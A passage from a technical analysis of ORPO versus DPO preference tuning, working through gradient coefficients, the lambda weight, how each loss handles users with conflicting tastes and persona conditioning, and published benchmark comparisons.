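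In the worked example this weight is 0.4. The factors $1/(1-P)$ are 2 and 1.67, so the penalty raises $\log P_w$ with a coefficient of 0.8 and lowers $\log P_l$ with a coefficient of 0.67, both multiplied by $\lambda$. The SFT term adds 1 to the coefficient on $\log P_w$. At $\lambda=0.1$ the total coefficients are 1.08 for the chosen response and 0.067 for the rejected one, a ratio of 16, so ORPO is mostly SFT.

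The factor $1/(1-P)$ increases with $P$, from 1.11 at $P=0.1$ to 10 at $P=0.9$, so it amplifies the gradient most when $P$ is high. Hong and colleagues write that it does so when $P$ is low. This may only be a wording mistake, because they write in the next sentence that adaptation to the chosen responses speeds up as their likelihood increases, which agrees with the formula.

The table shows the penalty's coefficients for several pairs before multiplication by $\lambda$. The last column is for a penalty that uses the plain ratio $P_w/P_l$, where the coefficient is the same for the chosen and rejected responses.

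| $P_w$ | $P_l$ | Odds ratio | Weight | Coefficient, chosen | Coefficient, rejected | Either side, probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 81 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 9.88 | 0.90 |

The odds ratio gives no extra boost to text that the model assigns low probability. When a model learns an unfamiliar style quickly under ORPO, it does so mainly because of the SFT term, whose coefficient is 1 at any probability. The factor matters most when the model assigns high probability to a rejected response, as in the last row, where the push against that response is about eleven times as strong as with a probability ratio.

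It also matters when both probabilities are high, which can happen late in training or when the two responses share most of their tokens, since the shared tokens count in both averages. At $\lambda=1$, the penalty's coefficients in the third row are five times the SFT term's coefficient. Persona pairs that express the same content in two tones could reach probabilities this high after several passes through the data.

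### Odds against probabilities

Hong and colleagues chose the odds ratio because they expected a probability ratio to suppress rejected responses too strongly when combined with SFT on a model that has not yet adapted to the task. For the same pair of probabilities, the log odds ratio is larger than the log probability ratio, so the loss falls with less separation between the responses. Suppose the chosen response's probability stays at 0.5 and training continues until the quantity inside the sigmoid reaches 3. The rejected response's probability has to fall to 0.047 with the odds ratio and to 0.025 with the probability ratio. If the log probability ratio is multiplied by a constant $\beta$, as in DPO, and $\beta$ is 0.2, it has to fall to about 0.00000015.

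To illustrate the point, the ORPO paper draws 50,000 pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1, treats them as probabilities, and plots both log-ratios, with the log probability ratio multiplied by a $\beta$ of 0.2 or 1.0. The log odds ratio has the wider spread in both cases. The spreads can also be calculated from the uniform distribution. The standard deviation is 2.57 for the log odds ratio and 1.41 for the log probability ratio before scaling by $\beta$, so the first is 1.8 times as wide when $\beta$ is 1 and nine times as wide when $\beta$ is 0.2. Most of the difference at 0.2 therefore comes from $\beta$, and setting $\beta$ to 1.8 would give the two ratios the same spread.

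Uniform draws also exaggerate the difference between the log odds ratio and the log probability ratio for real pairs, whose two probabilities are often close together. When both probabilities are near 0.2, the log odds ratio is only about 1.25 times as large.

A smaller $\beta$ also weakens each training step. When the chosen and rejected responses are equally probable, the gradient coefficient on the rejected response is 0.1 for a probability ratio with $\beta=0.2$, and at least 0.5 for an odds ratio. The probability ratio would suppress rejected responses more only if training went on long enough for the margin to matter.

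The paper's appendix has a more direct test. Hong and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions with AI-rated responses, once with each ratio and otherwise identical settings. With the probability ratio, the average per-token log-probability of the rejected responses quickly dropped below −4, which corresponds to a probability under about 0.018. With the odds ratio, it dropped that far only after the model had begun to overfit. This supports their prediction at those settings. The test doesn't separate the effect of odds from that of scale, which would require tuning $\beta$ for the probability version. The appendix also reports only log-probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the text got worse.

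The coefficients in the table fit this result. Once the chosen response is far ahead, the push against the rejected one nearly stops with the odds ratio (0.01) but continues with the probability ratio (0.10). Hong and colleagues call the odds ratio's discrimination mild, which is true for pairs the model already ranks correctly, but the odds ratio pushes harder than the probability ratio on pairs the model ranks badly wrong.

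Like ORPO, Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) combines an SFT term with a contrast between the two responses and has no reference model, but it uses a plain probability ratio without length averaging. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, shows the two losses side by side. When Yuan and colleagues trained models with CPO on Reddit summaries, the chosen responses became steadily more likely, so SFT and a probability ratio can work together, at least on that data.

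The best evidence on how much the odds matter comes from *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025), which tuned eight methods and trained them in the same two stages. Scoring responses by odds rather than by the ratio of policy to reference-model probabilities made no consistent difference. It mattered more whether the loss compared the two responses in a pair, as DPO and ORPO both do, or treated each response separately. The odds ratio is probably less important to ORPO's performance than its name suggests.

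### What $\lambda$ does

Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values of $\lambda$. At 0.1, the chosen responses became more likely, but the rejected ones remained almost as likely as the chosen ones and did not become less likely. At 0.5, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At 1.0, both became less likely, although the gap between them widened. A $\lambda$ of 1.0 had worked as intended for OPT-350M on HH-RLHF, where the likelihood of the chosen responses rose about as much as under SFT alone and only that of the rejected ones fell, so a value that works for one model and dataset may not work for another.

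The joint fall at $\lambda=1.0$ is the likelihood displacement also seen in DPO, but it is surprising here because ORPO's loss contains an SFT term. Suppose the average probabilities in the worked example dropped from 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.1. The odds ratio would rise to 2.25 and the penalty would fall from 0.511 to 0.368. But the SFT term would rise from 0.693 to 1.609, so the total loss would fall only if $\lambda$ were above 6.4, which is higher than any value Hong and colleagues tried.

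A more likely cause is that the two responses share parameters. Yuan and colleagues show that a small training step raises the chosen response's log-probability only if

$$d_w\,\|g_w\|^2 > d_l\,\langle g_w,g_l\rangle,$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and $d_w$ and $d_l$ are their coefficients in the update. The inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ measures how much a step that raises one response also raises the other. If it is large, lowering the rejected response drags the chosen one down too. In DPO the two coefficients are equal. An SFT term increases $d_w$ and so makes the condition easier to meet, which fits the rise in chosen responses that Yuan and colleagues saw with CPO and three other methods that favour the chosen response in this way.

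They did not analyse ORPO, but their general condition covers it if we take the gradients of the average log-probabilities. In the worked example, $d_w$ is 16 times $d_l$ at $\lambda=0.1$ and 2.7 times $d_l$ at $\lambda=1$. The protection is weaker when the rejected response starts out more probable than the chosen one. Suppose the friendly reply starts at 0.6 and the terse reply that Ana prefers starts at 0.3. The ratio of $d_w$ to $d_l$ is then 5.7 at $\lambda=0.1$ and only 1.09 at $\lambda=1$, hardly better than DPO's 1. A persona far from the model's usual style may need a large $\lambda$ to suppress that style, but a large $\lambda$ is also most likely to lower the probability of the chosen responses for such a persona.

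The value of $\lambda$ also affected what the models wrote. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, Mistral trained with $\lambda=1.0$ did worse on extraction, mathematics and reasoning than with $\lambda=0.1$, but better on science, humanities and roleplay. Hong and colleagues infer that a larger $\lambda$ fits the model more closely to the chosen responses in the training data, which helps with open-ended writing but hurts on questions with one right answer. Speaking in a given character is closer to roleplay than to mathematics, so persona training might benefit from a larger value than general training does, though one comparison on one model is thin evidence for this.

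Published values for this weight differ by up to a factor of ten. Hong and colleagues used 0.1 for their main Mistral models, 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.25 for Phi-2, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 1.0 worked best of the four values they tried for Llama 3.1 8B. Some software calls this weight "beta", but it is unrelated to DPO's $\beta$, so it makes no sense to copy a value from one method to the other.

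### What stands in for the reference model

DPO starts training from the reference model, uses it to limit how far the policy moves, and measures rewards relative to it. ORPO has no reference model and can start from any model, including one fresh from pretraining. Its SFT term partly limits how far the policy moves, but does so by keeping the policy close to the chosen responses in the data rather than to the model's earlier behaviour.

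Overtraining has different effects in DPO and ORPO. DPO's loss can approach its minimum even when the chosen responses have very little probability. ORPO's loss reaches zero only if the policy gives every token of every chosen response a probability of 1, so the danger of overtraining with ORPO is closer to memorisation.

Hong and colleagues found some sign of this concentration when they sampled several answers to each prompt and measured how similar they were. The average similarity was 0.89 for Phi-2 trained with ORPO and 0.80 for Phi-2 trained with SFT and then DPO. For Llama-2, the figures were 0.90 and 0.89. However, the ORPO models' answers to different prompts were less alike than the DPO models'. The two training procedures differed in more than the loss, so the SFT term may not be the whole explanation.

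Unlike DPO, ORPO has no explicit measure of distance from the starting model. Gorbatovski and colleagues multiplied ORPO's log-odds by a constant like DPO's $\beta$ and found that even large values did not bring the KL divergence near zero, although the constant still limited the size of the updates. In practice this difference matters less than it sounds, because DPO only weakly holds the model near its starting point when each pair has a single judgement. Still, someone who trains a model for one persona with ORPO should separately check abilities that the preference data does not exercise, since no term in the loss measures damage to them.

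Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 under DPO, but under ORPO the starting weight depends on how likely the model already is to produce each response. Suppose the friendly reply has a likelihood of 0.6 and the terse one 0.3. Ana's pair, which favours the terse reply, then starts with a weight of 0.78, and Ben's, which has the opposite labels, starts with 0.22. The penalty is therefore concentrated on pairs from users whose tastes go against the model's default style, while training on Ben's pair is mostly ordinary SFT.

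The missing zero point also complicates comparisons of reward accuracy. The natural ranking score for ORPO is the average log-probability, which orders responses the same way as the odds. An untrained model may already do well on this score if the persona matches how it tends to respond. DPO's reward accuracy reflects only what changed during training, so the same percentage can mean quite different things for the two methods.

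### What ORPO saves

ORPO does not have to keep a second model in memory, and Hong and colleagues point out that it needs half as many forward passes as DPO, two per pair instead of four. Total computation falls by less, because the backward passes through the policy take the same amount of work in both methods. By the count used earlier for DPO, ORPO uses six units per pair and DPO eight, a saving of a quarter.

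Most of that disappears if the developer stores the reference model's log-probabilities, and the memory saving shrinks when each user has a LoRA adapter.

Skipping the separate SFT stage saves more compute. One pass of SFT on the chosen responses takes three units per pair, so a pass of SFT followed by a pass of DPO takes eleven units, while a pass of ORPO takes six. But ORPO can easily use more compute overall if it runs for more passes. For their smaller models, Hong and colleagues ran ORPO for ten passes, and DPO for three after one of SFT. This adds up to 60 units per pair for ORPO and 27 for SFT and DPO together, although they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data and did not always need the full run. They trained their main Mistral models for a single pass.

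Skipping the SFT stage may also cost quality. Gorbatovski and colleagues noticed that the penalty can be written as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}=-\log P_w-\log(1-P_l)+\log\big(P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)\big).$$

The first part is the SFT loss again, so they asked whether ORPO's own SFT term is redundant. The algebra alone does not settle this, because the last part can offset the first. In the worked example, these two parts are 0.693 and −0.693, so they cancel and leave the 0.511 from the rejected response.

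The experiment is more persuasive. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.1 8B scored 14.8 per cent with ordinary one-stage ORPO and 24.1 per cent with a separate SFT stage followed by the penalty alone. Keeping the SFT term after a separate SFT stage gave only 13.4 per cent, so the extra stage does not explain the gain by itself. The SFT stage can also be small. In a further test, SFT on 5 to 10 per cent of a dataset of about 208,000 conversations was enough for every method to reach at least 95 per cent of its full-data score. All these tests measured general helpfulness, and the results could differ when the chosen responses are themselves examples of the persona's style.

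When a study reports results for "ORPO", it therefore matters whether the name refers to the original one-stage loss or to the penalty applied after SFT. We can conclude little about the odds ratio from a weak result with the one-stage loss.

### In what sense ORPO is a variant of DPO

ORPO trains on the same preference pairs as DPO, and both losses apply $-\log\sigma$ to the difference between a score for the chosen response and a score for the rejected one. Zhao and colleagues make the relation more precise. If the two responses have similar average probabilities and the chosen one is ahead, ORPO's penalty is close to

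$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{1-P_l}\big(\log P_w-\log P_l\big)\right).$$

This is DPO without the reference model, with log-probabilities averaged over length and $\beta$ replaced by $1/(1-P_l)$. In the worked example, the approximation gives 0.524 instead of 0.511. ORPO's counterpart to $\beta$ therefore varies from pair to pair and grows as the rejected response becomes more likely. It is never below 1, but it multiplies a per-token average. For two 100-token responses with $P_l=0.4$, it is equivalent to a $\beta$ of about 0.017 on the total log-probability, compared with DPO's usual 0.1.

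ORPO's loss resembles DPO's in form, but DPO's loss follows from the KL-constrained objective, and Hong and colleagues did not derive theirs from that objective or any similar one. Raheja and Pochhi list ORPO as a special case of a general loss, but ORPO does not fit that loss as written because the loss contains a reference model.

One can still read the penalty as a Bradley-Terry model in which a response's reward is its log-odds. The SFT term is outside that model and raises the chosen response's probability regardless of how strongly people prefer it. So even with unlimited data, minimising ORPO's full loss does not in general recover the preference probabilities that a Bradley-Terry reward would fit.

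## What each loss learns when users disagree

When people disagree about which of two replies is better, no model can satisfy all of their labels, and the loss determines the compromise. The analysis below assumes that each pair has many judgements and that the model is unrestricted, meaning that training can set the probability of every response to every prompt separately. A is the terse reply that Ana and people like her prefer, and B is the friendly reply that Ben and people like him prefer. A share $p$ of the judgements favour A, and the data do not record who made them.

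For DPO, let $m$ be the implicit reward of A minus that of B. The average loss is $-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$. Its derivative is $\sigma(m)-p$, so the best margin is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds of the vote. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses DPO in these terms, as a way of predicting preference log-odds. Because $m$ is $\beta$ times the change in the log-ratio of the two probabilities,

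$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

### An even split

If half the judgements favour A, the last term is zero and DPO keeps the reference model's odds of A over B. A model that wrote the friendly reply 20 times as often as the terse one would still do so after training. The average loss starts at its minimum, 0.693. Both replies can still lose probability to text outside the dataset, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirmed in experiments.

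ORPO has no reference model to preserve the original ratio. If the two replies are equally long, its SFT term and odds-ratio penalty are both lowest when the model writes each reply half the time, whatever ratio it started with.

Unequal lengths change this, because ORPO averages over the tokens within each response. If the terse reply has ten tokens and the friendly one has a hundred, the SFT term alone would give the terse reply 91 per cent of the probability, and the penalty alone would give it 84 per cent, even though the users are evenly divided. If the software instead averages over all the tokens in a batch, the SFT term alone would again give each reply half the probability.

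### A 70/30 split

If 70 per cent of the judgements favour A, DPO's best margin is $\ln(7/3)=0.847$. At $\beta=0.1$ the log-ratio shifts by 8.47, which multiplies the relative odds of the majority's reply by about 4,800. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove more generally that the optimal policy depends on the vote shares raised to the power $1/\beta$. In their example, 80 per cent of people prefer one response, and a model that was initially equally likely to write either response ends up writing the preferred one 99.9999 per cent of the time. The table shows the factor by which DPO's optimum multiplies the relative odds of the majority's reply.

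| Majority share | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.5 | 55 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 58 | $4\times10^{17}$ |
| 70% | 2.3 | 5.4 | 4,800 | $6\times10^{36}$ |
| 80% | 4 | 16 | 1,000,000 | $10^{60}$ |

This amplification comes from setting $\beta$ below 1, and Slocum and colleagues put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. At $\beta=1$ the odds would match the vote, apart from the reference model's bias. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, but removing it would make the amplification worse. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that maximising reward alone puts all the probability on the highest-reward response, even if only 51 per cent of people prefer it. They also stress that, with the penalty, the reference model's bias passes into the optimal policy even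 when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

Amplifying the majority view helps when people disagree because some of them made mistakes, since it removes noise. Slocum and colleagues suspect that such mistakes explain much of the 37 per cent disagreement between raters in HH-RLHF. Ben's taste for friendly replies is a real preference, though, and amplification suppresses it.

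A large factor also doesn't guarantee that the model will write the majority's reply. With the earlier reference log-probabilities of −90 for A and −70 for B, a shift of 8.47 still leaves A about 100,000 times less likely than B. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the exact condition. If the rejected response starts with a log-probability lead of $c$, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when the DPO loss on it is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Here that threshold is 0.127, but the loss on one of Ana's pairs at the 70/30 optimum is 0.357. A would overtake B only if the majority exceeded 88 per cent.

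ORPO's two terms can favour different splits between A and B on such data. For replies of equal length, the SFT term is lowest when the model writes A 70 per cent of the time. The penalty is lowest at an odds ratio of 7/3, but the corresponding split between whole replies depends on the average per-token probabilities. If the model only ever wrote A or B, these averages would be close to 1, and for replies of a hundred tokens the penalty would be lowest when the model wrote A about 64 per cent of the time, slightly below A's 70 per cent share of the vote.

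Real models spread their probability over many wordings, so the average per-token probabilities are well below 1. If B's average is 0.4, an odds ratio of 7/3 puts A's at 0.61. Over a hundred tokens, that difference compounds to make A about $10^{18}$ times as likely as B, compared with 4,800 times under DPO.

The weight $\lambda$ determines which term has the larger effect. Suppose both averages start at 0.4. The SFT term raises B's average log-probability with a coefficient of 0.3, the minority's share of the judgements, and the penalty lowers it with a coefficient of $0.33\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.1$ the net coefficient is 0.27, so the minority's reply still becomes more likely. At $\lambda=1$ it is −0.03, and the reply starts to become less likely. Published values of $\lambda$ span this range, so two studies of "ORPO on pooled data" could find opposite effects on the minority's reply.

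### Where the unrestricted model misleads

Most preference datasets have one judgement per pair, with Ana judging some prompts and Ben others. An unrestricted model could then fit both users' judgements without conflict by being terse on Ana's prompts and friendly on Ben's. Its margins could grow without limit, as Fisch and colleagues derive for pairs that never overlap, but it would learn nothing about how to answer a new prompt.

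The conflict returns because a real network generalises. In the simplest case, training changes only one parameter, which raises the terse reply relative to the friendly one by the same amount on every prompt. DPO's best value for that shift is again $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the results above still hold. A large network probably falls between these extremes. It may memorise some of the prompts on which each user's taste applied. The training loss would then drop below the limits given here, while behaviour on new prompts would follow the majority.

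The share $p$ is also a proportion of judgements, not of people. If 30 per cent of the users supply 70 per cent of the pairs, DPO amplifies their taste rather than the majority's.

### The objection to one reward for many users

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, point out that ordinary DPO implicitly assumes every user has the same preference probabilities, which they call preference uniformity. If 70% of the comparisons in the data favour A over B, DPO fits a 0.7 probability of preferring A for everyone. If each user's taste is consistent, that is off by 0.3 for users in the majority and 0.7 for those in the minority, and the minority's error grows with the size of the majority. Li and colleagues accept that the assumption may be reasonable for factual accuracy and safety, where one standard can serve everybody.

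Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extend this objection to three or more responses in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. A single margin can reproduce the vote between two responses, but with more, a mixture of users who each follow a Bradley-Terry model does not in general follow one itself, so no single reward fits the data. They prove that DPO then ranks responses by Borda count, where the ranking is by how much each response's probability changes relative to the reference model. A response's Borda count is the chance that a random user prefers it to a random alternative from the dataset, so it largely ignores how strongly users feel.

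Their example concerns summaries. One third of users strongly prefer long ones (reward 4, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), one third prefer short ones just as strongly, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones (1 against 0 for the others). Short and long summaries have the higher average reward, but medium ones win 50.3 per cent of comparisons with either. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO's optimum makes the medium summary 1.14 times as likely as each of the others, relative to the reference model. A policy that maximised average reward under the same KL penalty would make each of the others 28 times as likely as the medium one, again relative to the reference model. DPO favours medium summaries only slightly; the bigger problem is that it barely responds to the strong preferences of two thirds of users.

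The Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. In another of their examples, increasing a third response's share of the data from 2 to 4 per cent reverses DPO's ranking of the other two. Gopalan and colleagues traced a similar sensitivity to the limits of the network. Shirali and colleagues, however, find it even with an unrestricted model and infinite data, so a larger network would not remove it.

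More anonymous pairs would not help either. Shirali and colleagues prove that the average reward across users cannot be recovered from such data, and Raheja and Pochhi similarly report that pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify hidden types of user. ORPO has no obvious way around this, since its penalty fits a single score to the same choices and its SFT term copies the chosen replies regardless of who chose them.

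### The persona in the prompt

Conditioning on the user meets the objection, because the model can then learn the user-specific reward $r(x,y,u)$ of Xie and colleagues, and the preferences within each persona's prompts no longer come from two opposing groups. Ana picks the terse reply 88 per cent of the time, so the best margin for her is 2. At $\beta=0.1$, this shifts the log-ratio by 20, just enough to cancel the friendly reply's lead in the example above.

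A persona helps only to the extent that it captures how users' preferences differ. People who all ask for short answers may still disagree about bullet points or bluntness, and within that group DPO again amplifies the majority preference. Developers also need information about the user, and Xie and colleagues point out that standard preference data lack it.

Removing the disagreement can also remove what kept DPO's best margin finite, since simulated users often apply their persona's rule every time.

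A real network must also learn to use the persona. If it ignores the description, the result is the same as pooled training, and this failure is harder to notice when the data are unbalanced. When two personas contribute equal numbers of pairs with opposite labels, a model that ignores them can do no better than a loss of 0.693 and an accuracy of 50 per cent. With a 70/30 split, it can reach a DPO loss of 0.611 and an accuracy of 70 per cent by always favouring the majority's choice. An average accuracy of 70 per cent on such data is therefore no evidence of personalisation, and researchers should report accuracy for each persona. Dong and colleagues' reward model failed to learn opposed tastes from user identifiers, which shows that a network can fail to use this information even when the labels depend on it.

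### Predictions for persona training

These calculations suggest that pooled training should make a model follow the majority wherever users' tastes conflict. When users are evenly split on a trait, DPO should change the model little, while ORPO should move it towards a mixture of the two styles. Real training may depart from these predictions, and the mixture may be hard to see because Hong and colleagues found that ORPO models' answers to the same prompt were more alike than DPO models' were.

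When the target is a single persona, DPO should stay closer to the default assistant's style than ORPO does, because DPO's loss can fall while the default reply remains far more likely than the persona's. The effect should be strongest at high values of $\beta$ and for personas far from the model's usual style. It should be weaker if developers first run SFT on the persona's chosen replies, or if describing the persona in the prompt already changes how the reference model writes. This prediction assumes short training runs with small steps.

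ORPO should learn an unusual manner more easily than DPO, because its SFT term keeps pulling the model towards the chosen replies at full strength, however unlikely they were at the start. This should also make the model more likely to lose earlier knowledge, so ORPO should lose more than DPO on tests of facts and reasoning when both fit the persona equally well. The gap should narrow when researchers apply the odds-ratio penalty after a separate SFT stage and tune a scaling constant on the log-odds, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did, because the two methods then differ much less.

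## How the two methods compare on general helpfulness

Most published results for DPO and ORPO measure helpfulness by one standard for everybody. They show how strong each method is as a baseline and how easily the ranking of the two changes, but they cannot test the predictions about personas.

### DPO's first tests

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in the older pipeline. In their most controlled test, GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier labelled the more positive of two continuations as chosen. Because the classifier's scores were the true reward, the researchers could plot reward against each policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs covering all the methods, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared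 with a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. This is the closest of the early tests to training for a single persona, because one fixed preference determined every label.

The second test used Reddit posts and human preferences between summaries. DPO and PPO started from the same SFT model, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token, DPO won about 61 per cent of the time and PPO 57 per cent. PPO's results got much worse at higher temperatures. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36 per cent of the time and PPO 26 per cent.

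Human raters preferred DPO's Reddit summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. When GPT-4 compared the two methods, DPO won 47 per cent of the time if the prompt's only criterion was how well a summary covered the important points, and 54 per cent if the prompt also included conciseness.

A third test, on dialogue, is weaker evidence against PPO. Rafailov and colleagues could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the untuned Pythia-2.8B, the base model for their DPO training, so they compared DPO with a stand-in for PPO that picked the best of 128 sampled answers. DPO did about as well as this procedure, which needs much more computation. *Controlled Diversity* (2025) points out that later research often found PPO superior to both DPO and ORPO, so the 2023 results do not settle whether DPO is better than PPO.

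### ORPO's first tests

Hong and colleagues trained three models with ORPO on UltraFeedback and scored them on AlpacaEval. In version 1 of this benchmark, GPT-4 compares the models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. In version 2, a newer GPT-4 model compares them with GPT-4's answers. The table shows win rates in per cent.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
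| Phi-2 | SFT | 48.4 | 0.1 |
| Phi-2 | SFT, then DPO | 50.6 | 0.8 |
| Phi-2 | ORPO | 71.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama-2 7B | Meta's chat version | 71.3 | 5.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | ORPO | 81.3 | 9.4 |
| Mistral 7B | SFT, then DPO (Zephyr β) | 90.6 | 11.0 |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO | 87.9 | 11.3 |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO on cleaned data | 91.4 | 12.2 |

The Phi-2 result is less decisive than it looks because DPO started from an SFT model that won almost no comparisons on version 2. For Llama-2, SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO both produced output that Hong and colleagues could not evaluate. They take this as evidence that ORPO can learn a domain and a preference quickly from limited data. It could also mean that their SFT settings did not suit the model.

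The Mistral comparison is fairer, because a separate team developed Zephyr as a model in its own right. The two methods score close to each other in this comparison. Zephyr leads on version 1 when ORPO uses the ordinary data. ORPO leads by 0.3 points on version 2, which is smaller than the error of about one point on each score.

Hong and colleagues also trained OPT models of three sizes and used a reward model to judge the responses. On HH-RLHF, ORPO beat DPO 41.7 per cent of the time with 125 million parameters, 49.4 per cent with 350 million and 70.9 per cent with 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback, ORPO's win rate rose less, from 48.8 to 50.5 and then 57.8 per cent. They conclude that ORPO's advantage grows with model size. However, three small models are weak evidence of a trend, and the reward model was trained on the same preference dataset as the policies, so its scores partly measure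 how well each policy fits that dataset.

Model size can change how methods rank. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that SFT beat DPO and SimPO at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion the order reversed, with SimPO at 85.8 per cent accuracy, DPO at 83.9 and SFT at 76.4, partly because SFT gave some correct answers in the wrong format. The paper did not report on ORPO in its core comparison.

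### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Later studies often use DPO and ORPO as baselines for a third method. In *RePO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler loss and compared it with both in four settings, using three instruction-tuned models, which already follow instructions and chat. They tuned each baseline and evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2, correcting for the judge's bias towards long answers.

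Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, also included base models, which have only been pretrained. They first ran SFT on these, then averaged accuracy over six tests of instruction-following, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, trained two instruction-tuned models with LoRA, using the same learning rate for every method. The table gives their main results, which are averages of four runs with Mistral.

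| Study | Model | Measure | Before preference training | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 24.0 | 40.2 | 31.6 |
| Wu and colleagues | The same, with labels from a better reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | 24.0 | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 48.7 | 70.4 | 56.2 |
| Wu and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 19.0 | 20.3 | 24.0 |
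| Liu and colleagues | Mistral 7B base | Six tests | 25.4 | 26.8 | 31.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B base | Six tests | 31.9 | 33.9 | 34.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | Six tests | 34.9 | 34.2 | 32.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Six tests | 38.6 | 38.2 | 37.3 |
| Yao and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.41 | 7.08 | 7.42 |

In the survey, ORPO beats DPO on both base models and loses to it on both instruction-tuned ones. Liu and colleagues' own figures show ORPO with the highest average of any method on the Mistral base model but behind three others on the Llama 3 base model, although they write that it is highest on both.

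A single test, IFEval, accounts for most of the differences. It checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. On the Mistral base model, ORPO scored 28.4 and DPO 11.1, and that gap accounts for about 60 per cent of ORPO's lead in the average. On the instruction-tuned Mistral, ORPO lowered the score from 48.4 to 37.6, while DPO raised it slightly to 49.0. Knowledge scores barely changed, so the survey offers little support for the idea that ORPO erases more factual knowledge than DPO, but it does suggest that ORPO can damage an existing ability to follow instructions. Yao and colleagues, however, found that both methods slightly improved the IFEval score of an instruction-tuned Mistral.

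Which method scores higher can also depend on the measure. Wu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both followed the set-up from the SimPO paper, yet for the instruction-tuned Mistral, ORPO beats DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but trails it on the six tests. Similarly, DPO raised Llama 3's score on AlpacaEval 2 by 16 points without raising its average accuracy in the survey.

The contrast between base and instruction-tuned models may also come from the responses used in training. Liu and colleagues trained the base models on UltraFeedback's responses, which come from other models, but trained each instruction-tuned model on new responses it had generated itself. A model learns the most from ORPO's SFT term when the chosen responses are better than what it would write, and less when it wrote them itself. That could explain why ORPO does relatively well on base models, even if the type of starting model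 doesn't matter in itself.

Yao and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. They trained the instruction-tuned Mistral on UltraFeedback's own responses, and ORPO scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench. But SFT on the chosen responses alone reduced the score from 7.41 to 6.71, so imitation cannot explain why ORPO stayed level with the untrained model. DPO might also have done better with its own learning rate.

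### How much SFT comes first

Feng and Pilanci (2026) found a more one-sided result in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*. They trained three models on each of three datasets, running one pass of SFT on the dataset before preference training, and scored the results on AlpacaEval 2. With the length correction, DPO beat ORPO in all nine combinations, by 1.6 to 16.8 points. The 1.6-point lead is within the variation between runs.

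A group of 107 volunteers also chose between the outputs of four methods, including the paper's own. On educational dialogues, DPO received 28.8 per cent of the votes and ORPO 15.5 per cent, slightly less than SFT. On film reviews the gap was smaller, with 24.8 per cent for DPO and 20.1 per cent for ORPO. Over whole training runs on the larger models, ORPO used about a fifth more computation than DPO, although it used less per pair.

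Feng and Pilanci also report that DPO without prior SFT often failed to beat a large SFT model, whereas ORPO depended less on its starting point. *From SFT to RL* (2026) tested this dependence directly by starting both methods from the same SFT checkpoints on a task of finding security flaws in code. ORPO was ahead after one pass of SFT, but DPO was ahead after five. Going from one pass to five improved DPO's main score by 34.9 per cent and ORPO's by 14.5 per cent.

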